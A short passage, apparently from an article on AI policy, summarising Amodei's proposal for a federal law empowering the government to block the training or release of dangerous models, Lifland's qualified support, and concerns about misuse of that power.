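Amodei wants a federal law that would let the government block the release, and even the training, of dangerous models. Lifland supports that power despite "many huge problems with this", because companies cannot be relied on to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. Ownership would still affect how hard a developer looked for dangers and how candid it was with inspectors. The Pentagon dispute is a reason to limit this power carefully, since officials could use it against a company that had refused them something else. Amodei proposes a defined administrative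 process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.
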